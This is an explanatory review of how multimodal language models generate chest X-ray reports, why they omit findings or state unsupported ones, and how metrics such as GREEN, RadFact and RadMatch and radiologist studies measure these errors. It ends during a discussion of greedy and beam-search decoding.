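# Omitted and Unsupported Findings in Automated Chest X-ray Reports

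## How a model turns a chest X-ray into a written report

In automated chest X-ray report generation, a computer writes the free-text report that a radiologist would otherwise write about a chest X-ray. Most developers intend the result as a draft, which a radiologist reviews, edits and signs. The leading systems are radiology multimodal models, which are language models of the kind behind chatbots that accept images as well as text. Their prose is equally fluent whether or not the content is correct. A generated report can leave out something that is on the image or state something that is not, and both errors can arise from the ordinary way these models produce text, without any malfunction.

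### The parts of a report

Hospitals differ in layout, but most chest X-ray reports resemble this invented one:

> Indication: Central line placed this morning. Check position.
>
> Comparison: Chest X-ray of the previous day.
>
> Findings: Catheter tip in the superior vena cava. The heart is mildly enlarged. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax.
>
> Impression: Line in satisfactory position. Small left effusion.

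The indication section gives the reason for the examination, and the comparison section lists any earlier images the radiologist consulted. Many reports also have a technique section, which may record whether the patient was upright or lying down. A finding is an observation on the image, such as a pleural effusion, and the findings section describes each one with its location and attributes such as severity. The impression summarizes the findings in a conclusion and may add a likely diagnosis or advice on follow-up.

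*A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) notes that radiologists also record normal observations in the findings section. Some of these matter as much as any abnormality. For example, inserting a catheter into a large vein near the collarbone can puncture the lung and let air into the chest, a condition called pneumothorax. Doctors therefore order an X-ray afterwards to check the catheter's position and look for complications. They need the report to say "no pneumothorax", because if it does not mention the condition, they cannot tell whether the radiologist looked and found nothing or did not look. No report lists every disease the patient does not have, so radiologists choose which absences to mention based largely on the indication. *MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) states that the report should answer whatever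 question the indication poses.

Six conditions recur in the research on these models. Pneumothorax is air in the pleural space, between the lung and the chest wall, and pleural effusion is fluid in that space. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. Pulmonary edema is fluid that has leaked into the lung tissue, often because the heart is failing. Atelectasis is the collapse of part or all of a lung. Consolidation is lung whose air spaces contain fluid, pus or other material, so that it looks solid and white on the film. Radiologists can see consolidation, whereas pneumonia is a diagnosis that may explain it. Bannur and colleagues criticise the most widely used set of chest X-ray labels for mixing the two.

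The conditions also tend to occur together. Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues (2026) note in *CWCD* that heart failure causes both cardiomegaly and edema, and that a large effusion can press on the lung until part of it collapses. A model can learn these pairings from the text of reports alone.

### From pixels to words

MAIRA-2, the Microsoft model that Bannur and colleagues built, has a typical design. The software shrinks the X-ray and crops it to 518 by 518 pixels. A neural network called the image encoder then divides the image into a 37 by 37 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and outputs a list of numbers (a vector) for each of the 1,369 patches. The encoder has 87 million parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. Microsoft trained the encoder on chest X-rays beforehand, then kept its parameters fixed while training the rest of the model to write reports.

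A language model cannot use these vectors directly. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector. A small network called a projector or adapter, four layers deep in MAIRA-2, converts each patch vector into the same format as a word vector. The results are called visual tokens. Srivastava and colleagues compare them to "visual words", since the language model then processes image and text as one sequence. The number of visual tokens varies a good deal between designs. Google's MedGemma 1.5 takes larger images, 896 by 896 pixels, but according to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) it fits 85 of them into 21,760 tokens, or 256 each.

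The language model in MAIRA-2 is Vicuna, a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. Its input is the visual tokens, an instruction to describe the findings, and the text of the indication, technique and comparison sections where these exist. MAIRA-2 can also take a side view of the chest, the previous X-ray and the previous report. The language model uses this input to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. A findings section can take more than 200 of these steps, one for each token.

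A model of this type generates the report one token at a time, without having to list the findings first. The choice of next token determines both whether the report mentions an effusion and whether it uses "heart" or "cardiac silhouette".

### What training rewards

In mathematical terms, the model assigns a probability to every possible report y, given an image x and a prompt q. It does so one token at a time. For a report of T tokens y₁, …, y_T,

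p(y | x, q) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

where the product runs over all positions t from 1 to T. Each factor is the probability of one token given the image, the prompt and every token before it. The formula involves no approximation, because any probability distribution over sequences factors this way. What matters in practice is that the earlier tokens y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ are part of the evidence for the next one, on the same footing as the image.

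Training adjusts the parameters so that real reports become probable. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CCS*, give the usual loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

L = −(1/T) ∑ₜ log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q)

Here y is the report a radiologist wrote for image x, and the earlier tokens come from that report. Suppose the radiologist wrote "no" before "pneumothorax". The term for that position is about 0.1 if the model gave "no" a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave "no" a probability of 0.1. In a report of 100 tokens, that difference changes the average by about 0.02.

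The loss rewards the model for predicting the radiologist's next word and has no term for clinical importance. A bad guess about whether the radiologist would write "heart" or "cardiac silhouette" therefore changes the loss as much as an equally bad guess about a clinically important word. The loss does encourage the model to use the image, which often helps to predict the next word. But radiologists' habits of phrasing also help, and they may be enough on their own to predict much of a report.

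The model also learns any mistakes in the radiologists' reports. Radiologists at the Mayo Clinic re-read several hundred of the hospital's original reports for Sharma and colleagues and judged about 15% to contain at least one error. Only one of three reviewers flagged most of those errors, so the figure partly reflects differences of opinion. A model that reproduced its training reports perfectly would also reproduce the disputed statements.

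Some newer models are trained in additional stages. For MedGemma 1.5, Google used distillation, in which a smaller model learns to match the token probabilities of larger teacher models, and reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to a score for its output. These stages change the training objective, but the model still writes its reports one token at a time.

### Choosing each token

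The model gives a probability for each possible next token, and a separate rule, the decoding method, uses these probabilities to choose the text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same input always gives the same report. Sampling draws each token at random according to the probabilities, after a temperature setting τ has sharpened or flattened them. To apply the temperature, the software raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one.

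Suppose an X-ray shows a small pneumothorax, and at the word that determines whether the report mentions it, the model gives "No" a probability of 0.7 and "Small" 0.3. Greedy decoding always produces "No pneumothorax". Sampling at temperature 1 produces "Small" in 30% of attempts. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 reduces that to about 16%, and raising it to 2 increases it to about 40%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

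Beam search keeps several partial reports at each step instead of one. It extends them all, keeps the few with the highest total probability, and returns the best at the end. This can find sequences that greedy decoding misses. Suppose one opening word has probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, so the pair scores 0.30. Another opening word has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9, so that pair scores 0.36. Greedy decoding would choose the first opening word, but a beam of two would keep both and find the higher-scoring pair.

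In single-path decoding, the model writes one report token by token and returns it without comparing alternatives. Greedy decoding and drawing a single sample both work this way. Beam search does compare alternatives, but only by their probability under the same model. Evaluations usually use single-path decoding. Google tested MedGemma 1.5 at temperature 0, with one run per example in almost all cases, and Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding and sampling at temperature 0.5 as standard baselines. Neither method revises a token after choosing it, and every later choice depends on that token.

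### Omissions and unsupported assertions

An omission is a finding that is visible on the image but that the report leaves out or denies. A draft of the invented report above would contain an omission if it described the catheter and the heart but did not mention the left pleural effusion.

An unsupported assertion is a statement for which the image and the other inputs give no evidence. Researchers often call it a hallucination. For example, if the draft added "mild pulmonary edema" to the same report when the film showed no edema, the statement would be unsupported, even if edema often accompanies an enlarged heart.

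A single sentence can both miss a finding and make a false statement, as when the film shows a pneumothorax and the report contains "no pneumothorax". This is arguably worse than leaving the finding out, because it gives the doctor a reason to stop looking. Studies classify this case differently. Sharma and colleagues count a finding as omitted only if its whole sentence is missing. They put wrong denials among the "sentence errors", along with hallucinations and wrong locations, so their omission rate leaves out some findings that the report missed.

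Real drafts often contain several errors at once. Zhang and colleagues print two reports that one model produced for the same film. The radiologist's report, known as the reference report, described a mildly enlarged heart, mildly engorged lung vessels and a rounded opacity at the base of the right lung. The sampled report included the sentence "The lungs are clear", which contradicts the finding of an opacity. The greedy report omitted the opacity, exaggerated the size of the heart and misstated the position of a catheter tip. It also described little change since an earlier study, although the model had received only the current image.

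### Datasets and model families

Much of the evidence on these errors comes from three public collections. MIMIC-CXR, from a hospital in Boston, holds 377,110 images from 227,835 examinations, each with its report, and most of the models below were trained on it. Its test set has a far higher proportion of abnormal films than the full collection, so error rates measured on it do not apply directly to routine work. IU-Xray, also called OpenI, has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports from Indiana University, and researchers mainly use it to test models on unfamiliar data. CheXpert Plus, from Stanford, pairs 223,462 images with reports. Its official test set is not public, and Zhang and colleagues had only 62 test cases after filtering its validation set.

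Several model families appear repeatedly in the research. LLaVA-Rad combines an image encoder trained on biomedical pictures with Vicuna 7B. Its developers used GPT-4 to clean the training reports, which included removing references to earlier examinations. Libra, by contrast, has a connector designed to compare the current X-ray with a previous one. MAIRA-2 is the public version of Microsoft's MAIRA series. Sharma and colleagues developed its successor, MAIRA-X, from 2.4 million Mayo Clinic examinations. *A Vision-Language Foundation Model to Enhance Efficiency of Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2024) introduced CheXagent. The version now in use, CheXagent-2, has about 3 billion parameters.

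MedGemma, from Google, is the general-purpose member of the group and also handles scans, skin photographs and medical records. *Introducing MedGemma 2* (Mohta and Golden, 2026) announced the newest version on 3 December 2026. *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet* (Faisal, 2026) describes two sizes: one for hospital servers that has about 25 billion parameters and can work with images, and a small one for phones and laptops. Studies of MedGemma published before December tested version 1 or 1.5.

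Comparisons between these families need care because the models do not all perform the same task or receive the same images. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists MAIRA-2 as writing only the findings section, while MedGemma writes the findings and the impression. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), MAIRA-2 received the frontal and side views when both existed, but MedGemma 4B received only the frontal view because Google had designed the model for single images. Some findings, such as a small effusion behind the diaphragm or a compressed vertebra, require the side view, so a model without it will appear to omit them even if it made full use of the image it had.

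## How errors are counted and how common they are

Most published error rates come from software that compares each generated report with the reference report, because radiologists cannot re-read thousands of reports for every new model. Which errors are counted depends on how the software computes its score. Radiologists have also graded generated reports directly, but these studies are smaller and their results vary widely. In the most detailed automatic comparison, the best models missed important findings about twice as often as they stated unsupported ones.

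### What each score measures

The oldest scores count shared words. BLEU, which came from research on machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in the generated report also occur in the reference. ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that both reports contain in the same order. Neither takes account of what the words mean. Suppose a radiologist wrote:

> The heart is normal in size. There is a small left pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax.

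Draft A denies the effusion:

> The heart is normal in size. There is no pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax.

Draft B gets everything right in different words:

> Small effusion on the left. Cardiac silhouette within normal limits. No pneumothorax.

A simple overlap score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), combines precision (P), the share of the draft's words that match the reference, with recall (R), the share of the reference's words that match the draft. Draft A misses the only abnormality, but 14 of its 15 words match the 17-word reference, so its F1 is 0.88. Draft B is correct, but only 7 of its 12 words match, so its F1 is 0.48.

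CheXbert F1 avoids this by comparing labels instead of words. CheXbert is a small language model that labels a report for 14 categories, including common findings, support devices such as catheters, and "no finding". The score applies the F1 formula to the labels from the two reports. Micro-F1 pools all the categories, so common findings dominate it, while macro-F1 averages the categories, so rare findings count as much as common ones. The only abnormality in the reference is an effusion, so draft A scores 0 and draft B scores 1. But the labels do not record side or size, so a draft that described a large right effusion would also score 1. Anything outside the 14 categories has no effect on the score. Omitting "no pneumothorax" also has no effect, because the usual calculation counts only positive labels.

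RadGraph-F1 is more detailed. Its software extracts terms such as "effusion", "small" and "left" from each report, and the relations between them, then measures how many the two reports share. It can detect a wrong side or severity. However, the terms have to match exactly, so draft B would lose credit for writing "cardiac silhouette" instead of "heart". RadCliQ combines RadGraph-F1 with other scores, and a lower value is better. It is the default score on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for these models. According to *Reporting Practice Matters*, on 9 September 2026 ReXrank listed 29 models that write the findings section, but only nine that write both findings and impression.

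GREEN uses a language model as a judge. The judge reads both reports, counts the findings that match, and counts clinically significant errors of six kinds, which include missed findings, false findings, wrong locations and wrong severities. The score is

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

Draft A has two matches and one error, so it scores 0.67, and draft B scores 1. Normal findings also count as matches, which is a weakness of the score. If the radiologist had added four more normal statements and draft A had repeated them all, its score would rise to 6/7, or 0.86, even though it still omitted the effusion. Draft B, which lacks those four statements, would have three matches. If the judge counted just one of the four as a significant omission, draft B would score 0.75 and rank below draft A.

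RadFact, which Bannur and colleagues introduced with MAIRA-2, measures the two kinds of error separately. A language model splits the draft and reference reports into single statements and checks whether the other report supports each one. The share of the draft's statements that the reference supports is a form of precision, and it falls when the draft contains unsupported assertions. The share of the reference's statements that the draft supports is a form of recall, and it falls when the draft omits findings. Every statement has the same weight, so missing a pneumothorax lowers recall as much as missing a remark about an old rib fracture.

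### Scores for reports written without the image

One way to test a score is to apply it to reports produced without using the X-ray. Seibold, Jaus and colleagues (2026) did this in *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* while evaluating a new model, CheXTR. One baseline returned the same "normal" report for every patient, and another always returned the most common report in the training data. They scored both alongside trained models on 2,346 MIMIC-CXR examinations and 3,198 from OpenI, using one frontal image per examination.

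| Source of the report | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, OpenI | CheXbert micro-F1, MIMIC-CXR | CheXbert micro-F1, OpenI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant "normal" report | 0.160 | 0.615 | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| Most common training report | 0.188 | 0.649 | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| CheXagent-2 | 0.310 | 0.407 | 0.580 | 0.399 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 0.297 | 0.487 | 0.540 | 0.521 |
| MAIRA-2 | 0.308 | 0.597 | 0.551 | 0.523 |
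| CheXOne | 0.317 | 0.608 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.280 | 0.649 | 0.458 | 0.491 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.309 | 0.638 | 0.501 | 0.496 |

On OpenI, the constant report has a higher GREEN score than CheXagent-2, LLaVA-Rad and MAIRA-2, and matches CheXOne within the margin of error. No model beats the most common training report. This is because most OpenI films are normal or nearly so, and a list of normal findings therefore matches most of what the radiologist wrote. On MIMIC-CXR, where most test films show some abnormality, the same constant report's score falls to 0.160, and every model in the table scores well above it.

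A GREEN score on OpenI therefore means little without this baseline. *TransXplainRRG* (Mondal, Pham and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.605 for its own model on the same collection and 0.584 for MAIRA-2, and presents the difference as an advantage. Both scores are below the 0.615 that Seibold and colleagues obtained without using any images, although the two groups used slightly different sets of cases.

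CheXbert micro-F1 can also reward a constant report, because "no finding" is one of its categories. On OpenI, the constant report scores 0.420, higher than CheXagent-2. The order reverses on macro-F1, where the constant report scores 0.040 and CheXagent-2 scores 0.277.

Qwen3.5, in the last row, is a general-purpose model with about 9 billion parameters and no special training on chest X-rays. Its GREEN score on MIMIC-CXR equals MAIRA-2's, but its CheXbert F1 is lower, which suggests that it states fewer of the abnormalities correctly. When given all the available images instead of one, it scored 0.669 on OpenI and was the only model Seibold and colleagues tested that beat the most common training report on that dataset. General-purpose models vary considerably on this task, since InternVL3, which is similar in size, scored only 0.182 on MIMIC-CXR, not much above the constant report. Both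 models are small, and the study did not include the largest commercial models.

### Matching findings one by one

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that records every finding instead of producing only a score. The method uses a language model, by default the open model Gemma 4 31B, in three stages.

The language model first splits each report into findings, the smallest statements that could affect a patient's care. It marks each one as normal or abnormal, notes the side of the body, and assigns it to one of four levels: critical, urgent, notable or routine. The level of a normal statement depends on why the doctor ordered the scan. For example, "no pulmonary embolism" is critical if the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lung, and may be routine otherwise.

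Next, the model pairs findings that concern the same structure and the same abnormality, even if the reports word them differently. One finding can match several, so "bilateral effusions" in the reference can match a separate right and left effusion in the draft. "Moderate pulmonary edema" and "no pulmonary edema" also form a pair, which the software can record as one contradiction. A simpler method might count an omission and an unsupported assertion instead.

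Finally, fixed rules and the language model compare each pair on ten attributes, such as location, severity and certainty, and classify each difference as major or minor. A reference finding with no match in the draft counts as missed, unless it is a routine normal statement. An abnormality in the draft counts as unsupported if it has no match in the reference. The main result is the number of significant errors (those above the routine level) per report.

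To check the method, three radiologists reviewed 1,091 of its decisions on 60 examinations. They confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors, but agreed less often with its judgments of importance. Of 100 errors the method had rated significant, they kept 75 as significant, downgraded 21 to insignificant and rejected four. They also raised ten errors from insignificant to significant and added three that the method had missed. Only 12 of the 60 examinations were X-rays and the rest were CT scans, which weakens the audit as evidence about chest X-rays. The radiologists also saw each decision before judging it, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had marked the reports independently.

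Corbière and colleagues also compared several scores with error counts that radiologists had made without seeing the software's decisions. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 when a score and the radiologists rank all reports in the same order and 0 when the two rankings are unrelated. On the ReXVal collection, τ was 0.79 for RadMatch, 0.63 for GREEN, 0.57 for both RadFact and RadGraph-F1, and 0.35 for BLEU. Two groups of radiologists would agree at about 0.81. But the "generated" reports in ReXVal are reports that radiologists wrote about other patients. RadEvalExpert contains 624 reports by actual models. On that collection, where the scores were compared with counts of significant errors only, τ was 0.52 for RadMatch, 0.23 for RadFact, 0.18 for GREEN, and zero for RadGraph-F1 and BLEU. On this evidence, choosing between models by either of the last two scores would be no better than chance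 at finding the one with fewer serious errors.

Corbière and colleagues used RadMatch to evaluate ten chest X-ray models, an empty report, and a template (a fixed report containing only normal findings). The table gives significant errors per report for some of the models, with missed and unsupported findings in brackets. "Missed" includes findings that the draft mentioned but got seriously wrong. Recall is the share of significant findings in the reference that the draft conveyed without a major error.

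| Source of the report | MIMIC-CXR errors (missed + unsupported) | MIMIC-CXR recall | IU-Xray errors (missed + unsupported) | IU-Xray recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXagent-2 | 2.08 (1.45 + 0.63) | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.27 + 0.20) | 0.58 |
| CheXOne | 2.27 (1.48 + 0.78) | 0.48 | 0.44 (0.26 + 0.18) | 0.60 |
| MAIRA-2 | 2.28 (1.65 + 0.63) | 0.42 | 0.37 (0.28 + 0.09) | 0.56 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 2.62 (1.78 + 0.84) | 0.38 | 0.62 (0.35 + 0.27) | 0.46 |
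| MedGemma 27B | 3.31 (2.09 + 1.22) | 0.27 | 0.94 (0.36 + 0.57) | 0.44 |
| Normal template | 2.53 (2.48 + 0.05) | 0.13 | 0.38 (0.37 + 0.01) | 0.43 |
| Empty report | 2.86 (2.86 + 0) | 0 | 0.65 (0.65 + 0) | 0 |

CheXagent-2, the best model on MIMIC-CXR, conveyed only about half of the significant findings. It missed 1.03 fewer findings per report than the template but added 0.58 more unsupported ones, which offset more than half of the gain. CheXOne and MAIRA-2 also beat the template on that dataset, but the other seven models did not. MedGemma 27B made more significant errors than an empty report, mainly because it added 1.22 unsupported findings per report. Corbière and colleagues describe its answers as chat-like, with many hedged statements.

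The low error counts on IU-Xray are weak evidence of model quality because a typical reference report there has only 0.65 significant findings, compared with 2.9 on MIMIC-CXR. About half of those 0.65 are important normal statements. MAIRA-2's 0.37 errors are statistically indistinguishable from the template's 0.38. CheXOne had the highest recall, 0.60, but made more errors than the template because it also made more claims that the reference did not support.

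MAIRA-2, CheXagent-2 and CheXOne again beat the template on the third collection, CheXpert Plus, with 2.19 to 2.39 errors per report compared with 2.98 for the template. That test set is too small to rank the three models. Overall, models beat the template in six of 30 comparisons.

These totals may be too low. On RadEvalExpert, RadMatch found 2.18 significant errors per report, while radiologists found 3.94. In the audit, the bias was toward counting too many significant errors, since the radiologists downgraded more errors than they upgraded. Comparisons between models scored by the same judge are therefore more reliable than the absolute numbers.

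### What radiologists found

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) graded reports against the X-ray itself rather than a reference report. The study selected 478 adults who had come to a Seoul emergency department with fever or respiratory symptoms and had a chest X-ray and a CT scan on the same day. Five models wrote a report from the frontal X-ray alone: MAIRA-2, MedGemma, Alibaba's Lingshu, Harvard's MedVersa and a commercial system called AIRead. Three thoracic radiologists then graded those reports and the hospital's original one without being told who had written which, producing 1,434 gradings for each source.

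The graders used RADPEER, a scale that American radiologists use to check each other's work. Its worst grade, 3b, is for an unacceptable miss that matters clinically. The graders also judged whether each report was acceptable with at most minor edits, and whether it contained a hallucination. Separately, the researchers checked individual findings against the CT scans. The results can be used to calculate how often each source missed an effusion or reported one that was not there.

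| Source | Grade 3b | Acceptable | Hallucination | Effusions missed (of 202) | False effusions (of 276 patients without one) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% | 57% | 3% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% | 32% | 8% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% | 28% | 25% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% | 56% | 9% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% | 52% | 3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% | 79% | 10% |

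In the hallucination column, the graders counted only information that nobody could obtain from a single frontal film, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray, a measurement or a conversation with the patient's doctor. They classified a false effusion as a wrong finding, not a hallucination. This is how MAIRA-2 could have the most hallucinations, at 17.4%, but report far fewer false effusions than MedGemma. Unsupported assertions in the wider sense include both hallucinations and wrong findings.

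MedGemma tended to report findings that were absent, whereas Lingshu tended to miss findings. MedGemma missed the fewest effusions but reported one in a quarter of the patients who had none. It caught 77% of lung opacities, which include consolidation, but falsely reported them in 53% of the patients without them. Lingshu missed 84% of opacities and all nine cases of pneumothorax, yet graders rated 88% of its reports as clearly written, compared with 78% of the radiologists' reports.

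AIRead's results are the best published here for any model, and on most measures better than the radiologists', but there are several reasons for caution. The paper lists Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, among its authors' affiliations. The graders could probably guess some of the sources, since the radiologists' reports had a median length of five words and MedGemma's had 275. During part of the period, a national strike left board-certified specialists covering the emergency department on top of their normal work, and they received slightly more 3b grades than the residents had before the strike (15.8% and 13.3%). However, some radiologists may have seen the CT scan before finishing their report, which would have helped them.

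A pilot study in Brisbane produced a less favorable result for a different model, CXRMate-2. In *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues tested it on 120 examinations chosen to represent eight common findings. Three consultant radiologists each compared the generated report with the original radiologist's report, without knowing which was which. They preferred the generated report or rated the two as equal in 43% of the 360 comparisons. The figure was 46% for simple effusions and 33% for pulmonary congestion. When they preferred the radiologist's report, it was often because it was more complete or precise, whereas they more often preferred the generated reports for readability. The abstract does not count omissions and unsupported assertions separately, but it describes the generated reports as "commonly judged inferior for recall".

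Mondal and colleagues instead assessed what harm the errors could do. A radiologist read 100 reports that TransXplainRRG had written for MIMIC-CXR films, only five of which were normal. In 48 reports, the radiologist found an error that could harm the patient immediately, such as a missed pneumothorax, and in 35, an error with possible long-term consequences, such as a missed enlarged heart. Seventeen reports had both kinds of error, and 34 had no identifiable risk. When the radiologist ignored errors about catheters, tubes and other devices, the number without risk rose to 50. The model often described some of a patient's devices and left out others. Mondal and colleagues also list missed nodules, findings on the wrong side and invented findings such as emphysema, but give no separate counts.

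The share of reports counted as correct can depend heavily on whether minor omissions are allowed. Three radiologists assessed 135 reports from *CPVB-RG* (2026), a model designed to use information from earlier examinations, and judged 89.6% correct overall. That total combines the 60.7% that were completely correct with the 28.9% that had minor omissions. Another 5.9% contained incorrect statements, important omissions or both, and 4.4% were wrong throughout. One radiologist made each initial assessment and the other two reviewed it, so these were not three independent opinions.

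Results also depend on how many of the films are normal. In *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, experts rated 68% of MedGemma's reports on normal films as equal or superior to the originals, but only 49% of those on abnormal films. They thought 81% of all its reports would lead to the same or better clinical decisions. ReachMD describes a larger study, across several care settings, in which radiologists accepted 88.4% of generated reports and 89.2% of human ones. The generated reports included more of the abnormalities that needed attention, but also more false alarms. Most of the thoracic radiologists in an accompanying survey still did not consider the generated reports reliable enough to replace human ones.

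The graders often disagreed. In Brisbane, all three gave the same answer for only 36% of examinations, and the kappa statistic, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. When a second radiologist assessed the 100 TransXplainRRG reports, the two radiologists chose the same risk category for 55. For CT reports, Corbière and colleagues found that radiologists agreed fairly well on how many errors a report contained (τ = 0.69) but less well on how many were significant (0.40). A percentage based on one or two graders could therefore have been quite different with other graders.

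### Why the reference report is an imperfect standard

All the automatic scores treat the radiologist's report as the truth, but that report is often incomplete. In the Seoul study, CT showed an enlarged heart in 75 patients. The radiologists' reports mentioned it for 16 of these patients, and AIRead's reports mentioned it for 65. A score that used the radiologists' reports as its reference would count most of AIRead's correct statements about enlarged hearts as unsupported. RadMatch has the same limitation, because it treats anything the reference does not mention as absent.

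Many of these gaps are deliberate. In one case that Mondal and colleagues present, a doctor had ordered an X-ray to check a new catheter. The radiologist described the catheter, said there was no pneumothorax and added that the film was "otherwise" unchanged. The model's report did not mention the catheter. It described a pacemaker, which was visible on the film but absent from the radiologist's report, perhaps because an earlier report had already covered it. An automatic score would penalize the model for mentioning the pacemaker, even though the statement was correct.

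Radiologists also have information that the model lacks. *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking* notes that the radiologists who wrote the MIMIC-CXR reports had clinical information about the patients and may have discussed them with the treating doctors. This helps radiologists choose between possible diagnoses, but it can also narrow what they look for and describe. For the eye-tracking dataset, a radiologist therefore read 1,083 of the films again without knowing why they had been ordered. If a reference report contains "pneumonia" because the patient had a fever, a model that was given only the film and outputs "opacity" may appear to have missed a finding. A model without the previous X-ray also cannot determine that an effusion has grown.

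A generated report can receive different scores when compared with two reference reports that have the same medical content. *Reporting Practice Matters* used a language model to rewrite reference reports in other styles, for example by shortening the list of normal findings or using broader anatomical terms. Radiologists compared 480 of the rewritten reports with the originals and found a difference that could change a patient's treatment in only six. The rewriting had a much larger effect on scores. In one case, CheXagent-2 missed an old scar-like nodule in the lung but correctly reported that the pleura was normal, and its report had a GREEN score of 0.833. After the normal findings in the reference were condensed into a summary, GREEN counted no matches, and the same generated report scored 0.

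Such changes can also change how models rank. On MIMIC-CXR, Libra ranked first of nine models by RadCliQ and CheXOne third. When the references listed fewer normal findings, CheXOne moved to first place and Libra to second. Some models have a style that suits certain references. MedVersa used the word "cardiomediastinal" in 60% of its reports on one dataset and MedGemma 4B in fewer than 1%, so references that used the same term raised MedVersa's score and lowered MedGemma's. Model rankings by CheXbert F1 were among the most stable, as were those by CRIMSON, a newer language-model score that ignores normal findings. Ignoring them also means that CRIMSON cannot detect a missing "no pneumothorax" after a catheter insertion.

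A CT scan provides a standard that does not depend on what a radiologist chose to write down, but it shows more than an X-ray can. Lim and colleagues warn that emphysema and very small nodules may be invisible on an X-ray, so some of the apparent omissions in their study were findings that neither a model nor a radiologist could have seen. But AIRead reported 51 more true effusions than the radiologists did from the same X-rays, and only 15 more false ones, which suggests that many of the effusions missing from the radiologists' reports were visible.

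## Why a single decoding path does not correct its own errors

Zhang and colleagues attribute some omissions and unsupported assertions to single-path decoding. They argue that one bad step can omit a finding or invent one, "with no mechanism for recovery". This claim motivates their method, which selects one report from several, but their experiments do not test it directly. The claim also combines three problems: the software cannot withdraw a token after choosing it, every later token depends on the earlier ones, including the wrong ones, and the most probable wording may not be the most accurate. A remedy for one of these problems can leave the other two unsolved.

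### Competing wordings

Suppose a film shows a small left pleural effusion, and the model is about to write its sentence about the pleura. These probabilities are invented:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| No pleural effusion. | 0.40 |
| Small left pleural effusion. | 0.15 |
| Trace effusion on the left. | 0.15 |
| Left pleural effusion, small. | 0.15 |
| Minimal left effusion. | 0.15 |

The last four sentences mean the same thing and have a combined probability of 0.60. Greedy decoding still writes "No pleural effusion" because no other single sentence has a probability above 0.15. As a result, the report is negative for effusion even though the model assigns a higher probability to its presence than to its absence.

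Sampling at temperature 1 would report the effusion in 60% of attempts. At temperature 0.5, the relative weights become 0.16 for the denial and 0.0225 for each of the other sentences, so the effusion appears in only 36% of attempts. A low temperature makes reports more consistent, but it also favors whichever meaning has a single standard phrase.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this effect in the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, which they tested on multiple-choice questions. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada", but it rated "Canada" above "U.S. of A.", a rare way of writing the correct answer. They considered free text less vulnerable because the output is likely to be valid if most of the probability is on valid wordings. In the effusion example, this is true of sampling at temperature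 1 but not of greedy decoding.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition between wordings cannot change the result if the probability on the remaining wordings is smaller than the gap between the top two choices. In the example, the denial leads each effusion sentence by 0.25, and the other three effusion sentences hold 0.45, so competition can decide the outcome. If the denial had a probability of 0.70 and the four effusion sentences 0.075 each, the gap would be 0.625 and the remainder only 0.225. Greedy decoding would still deny the effusion, but the model would also assign a higher probability to its absence than to its presence.

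Greedy decoding chooses one token at a time, so its output also depends on where the sentences diverge. In the table, all five sentences start with different words. If they all started with "There is", the next token would be "a" with probability 0.60 or "no" with probability 0.40, and greedy decoding would choose "a" and report the effusion.

The example does not show how often this happens in real reports, but a result from Zhang and colleagues is consistent with it. They tested their own model on MIMIC-CXR at five temperatures. Greedy decoding had the lowest CheXbert F1 over 14 categories, 0.411, compared with 0.442 to 0.452 for the four sampling temperatures. Over five common findings, the difference almost disappeared (0.497 for greedy and 0.487 to 0.504 for sampling). Radiologists may describe the less common findings in more varied ways, which would split each finding's probability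 further. However, the F1 scores do not show whether greedy decoding increased omissions or false findings.

### Why beam search does not solve this

Beam search partly addresses the inability to withdraw tokens, since it can drop a partial report that started badly. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, beam search consistently finds more probable text than greedy decoding, though not always the most probable. But it ranks each exact wording separately instead of adding up the probabilities of sentences that mean the same thing.

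A more thorough search can even make the result worse. In the version where every sentence starts with "There is", greedy decoding picks "a" next and writes an effusion sentence with a total probability of 0.15. A beam of two keeps both "There is a" and "There is no", and returns "There is no pleural effusion" because its total probability is higher, at 0.40.

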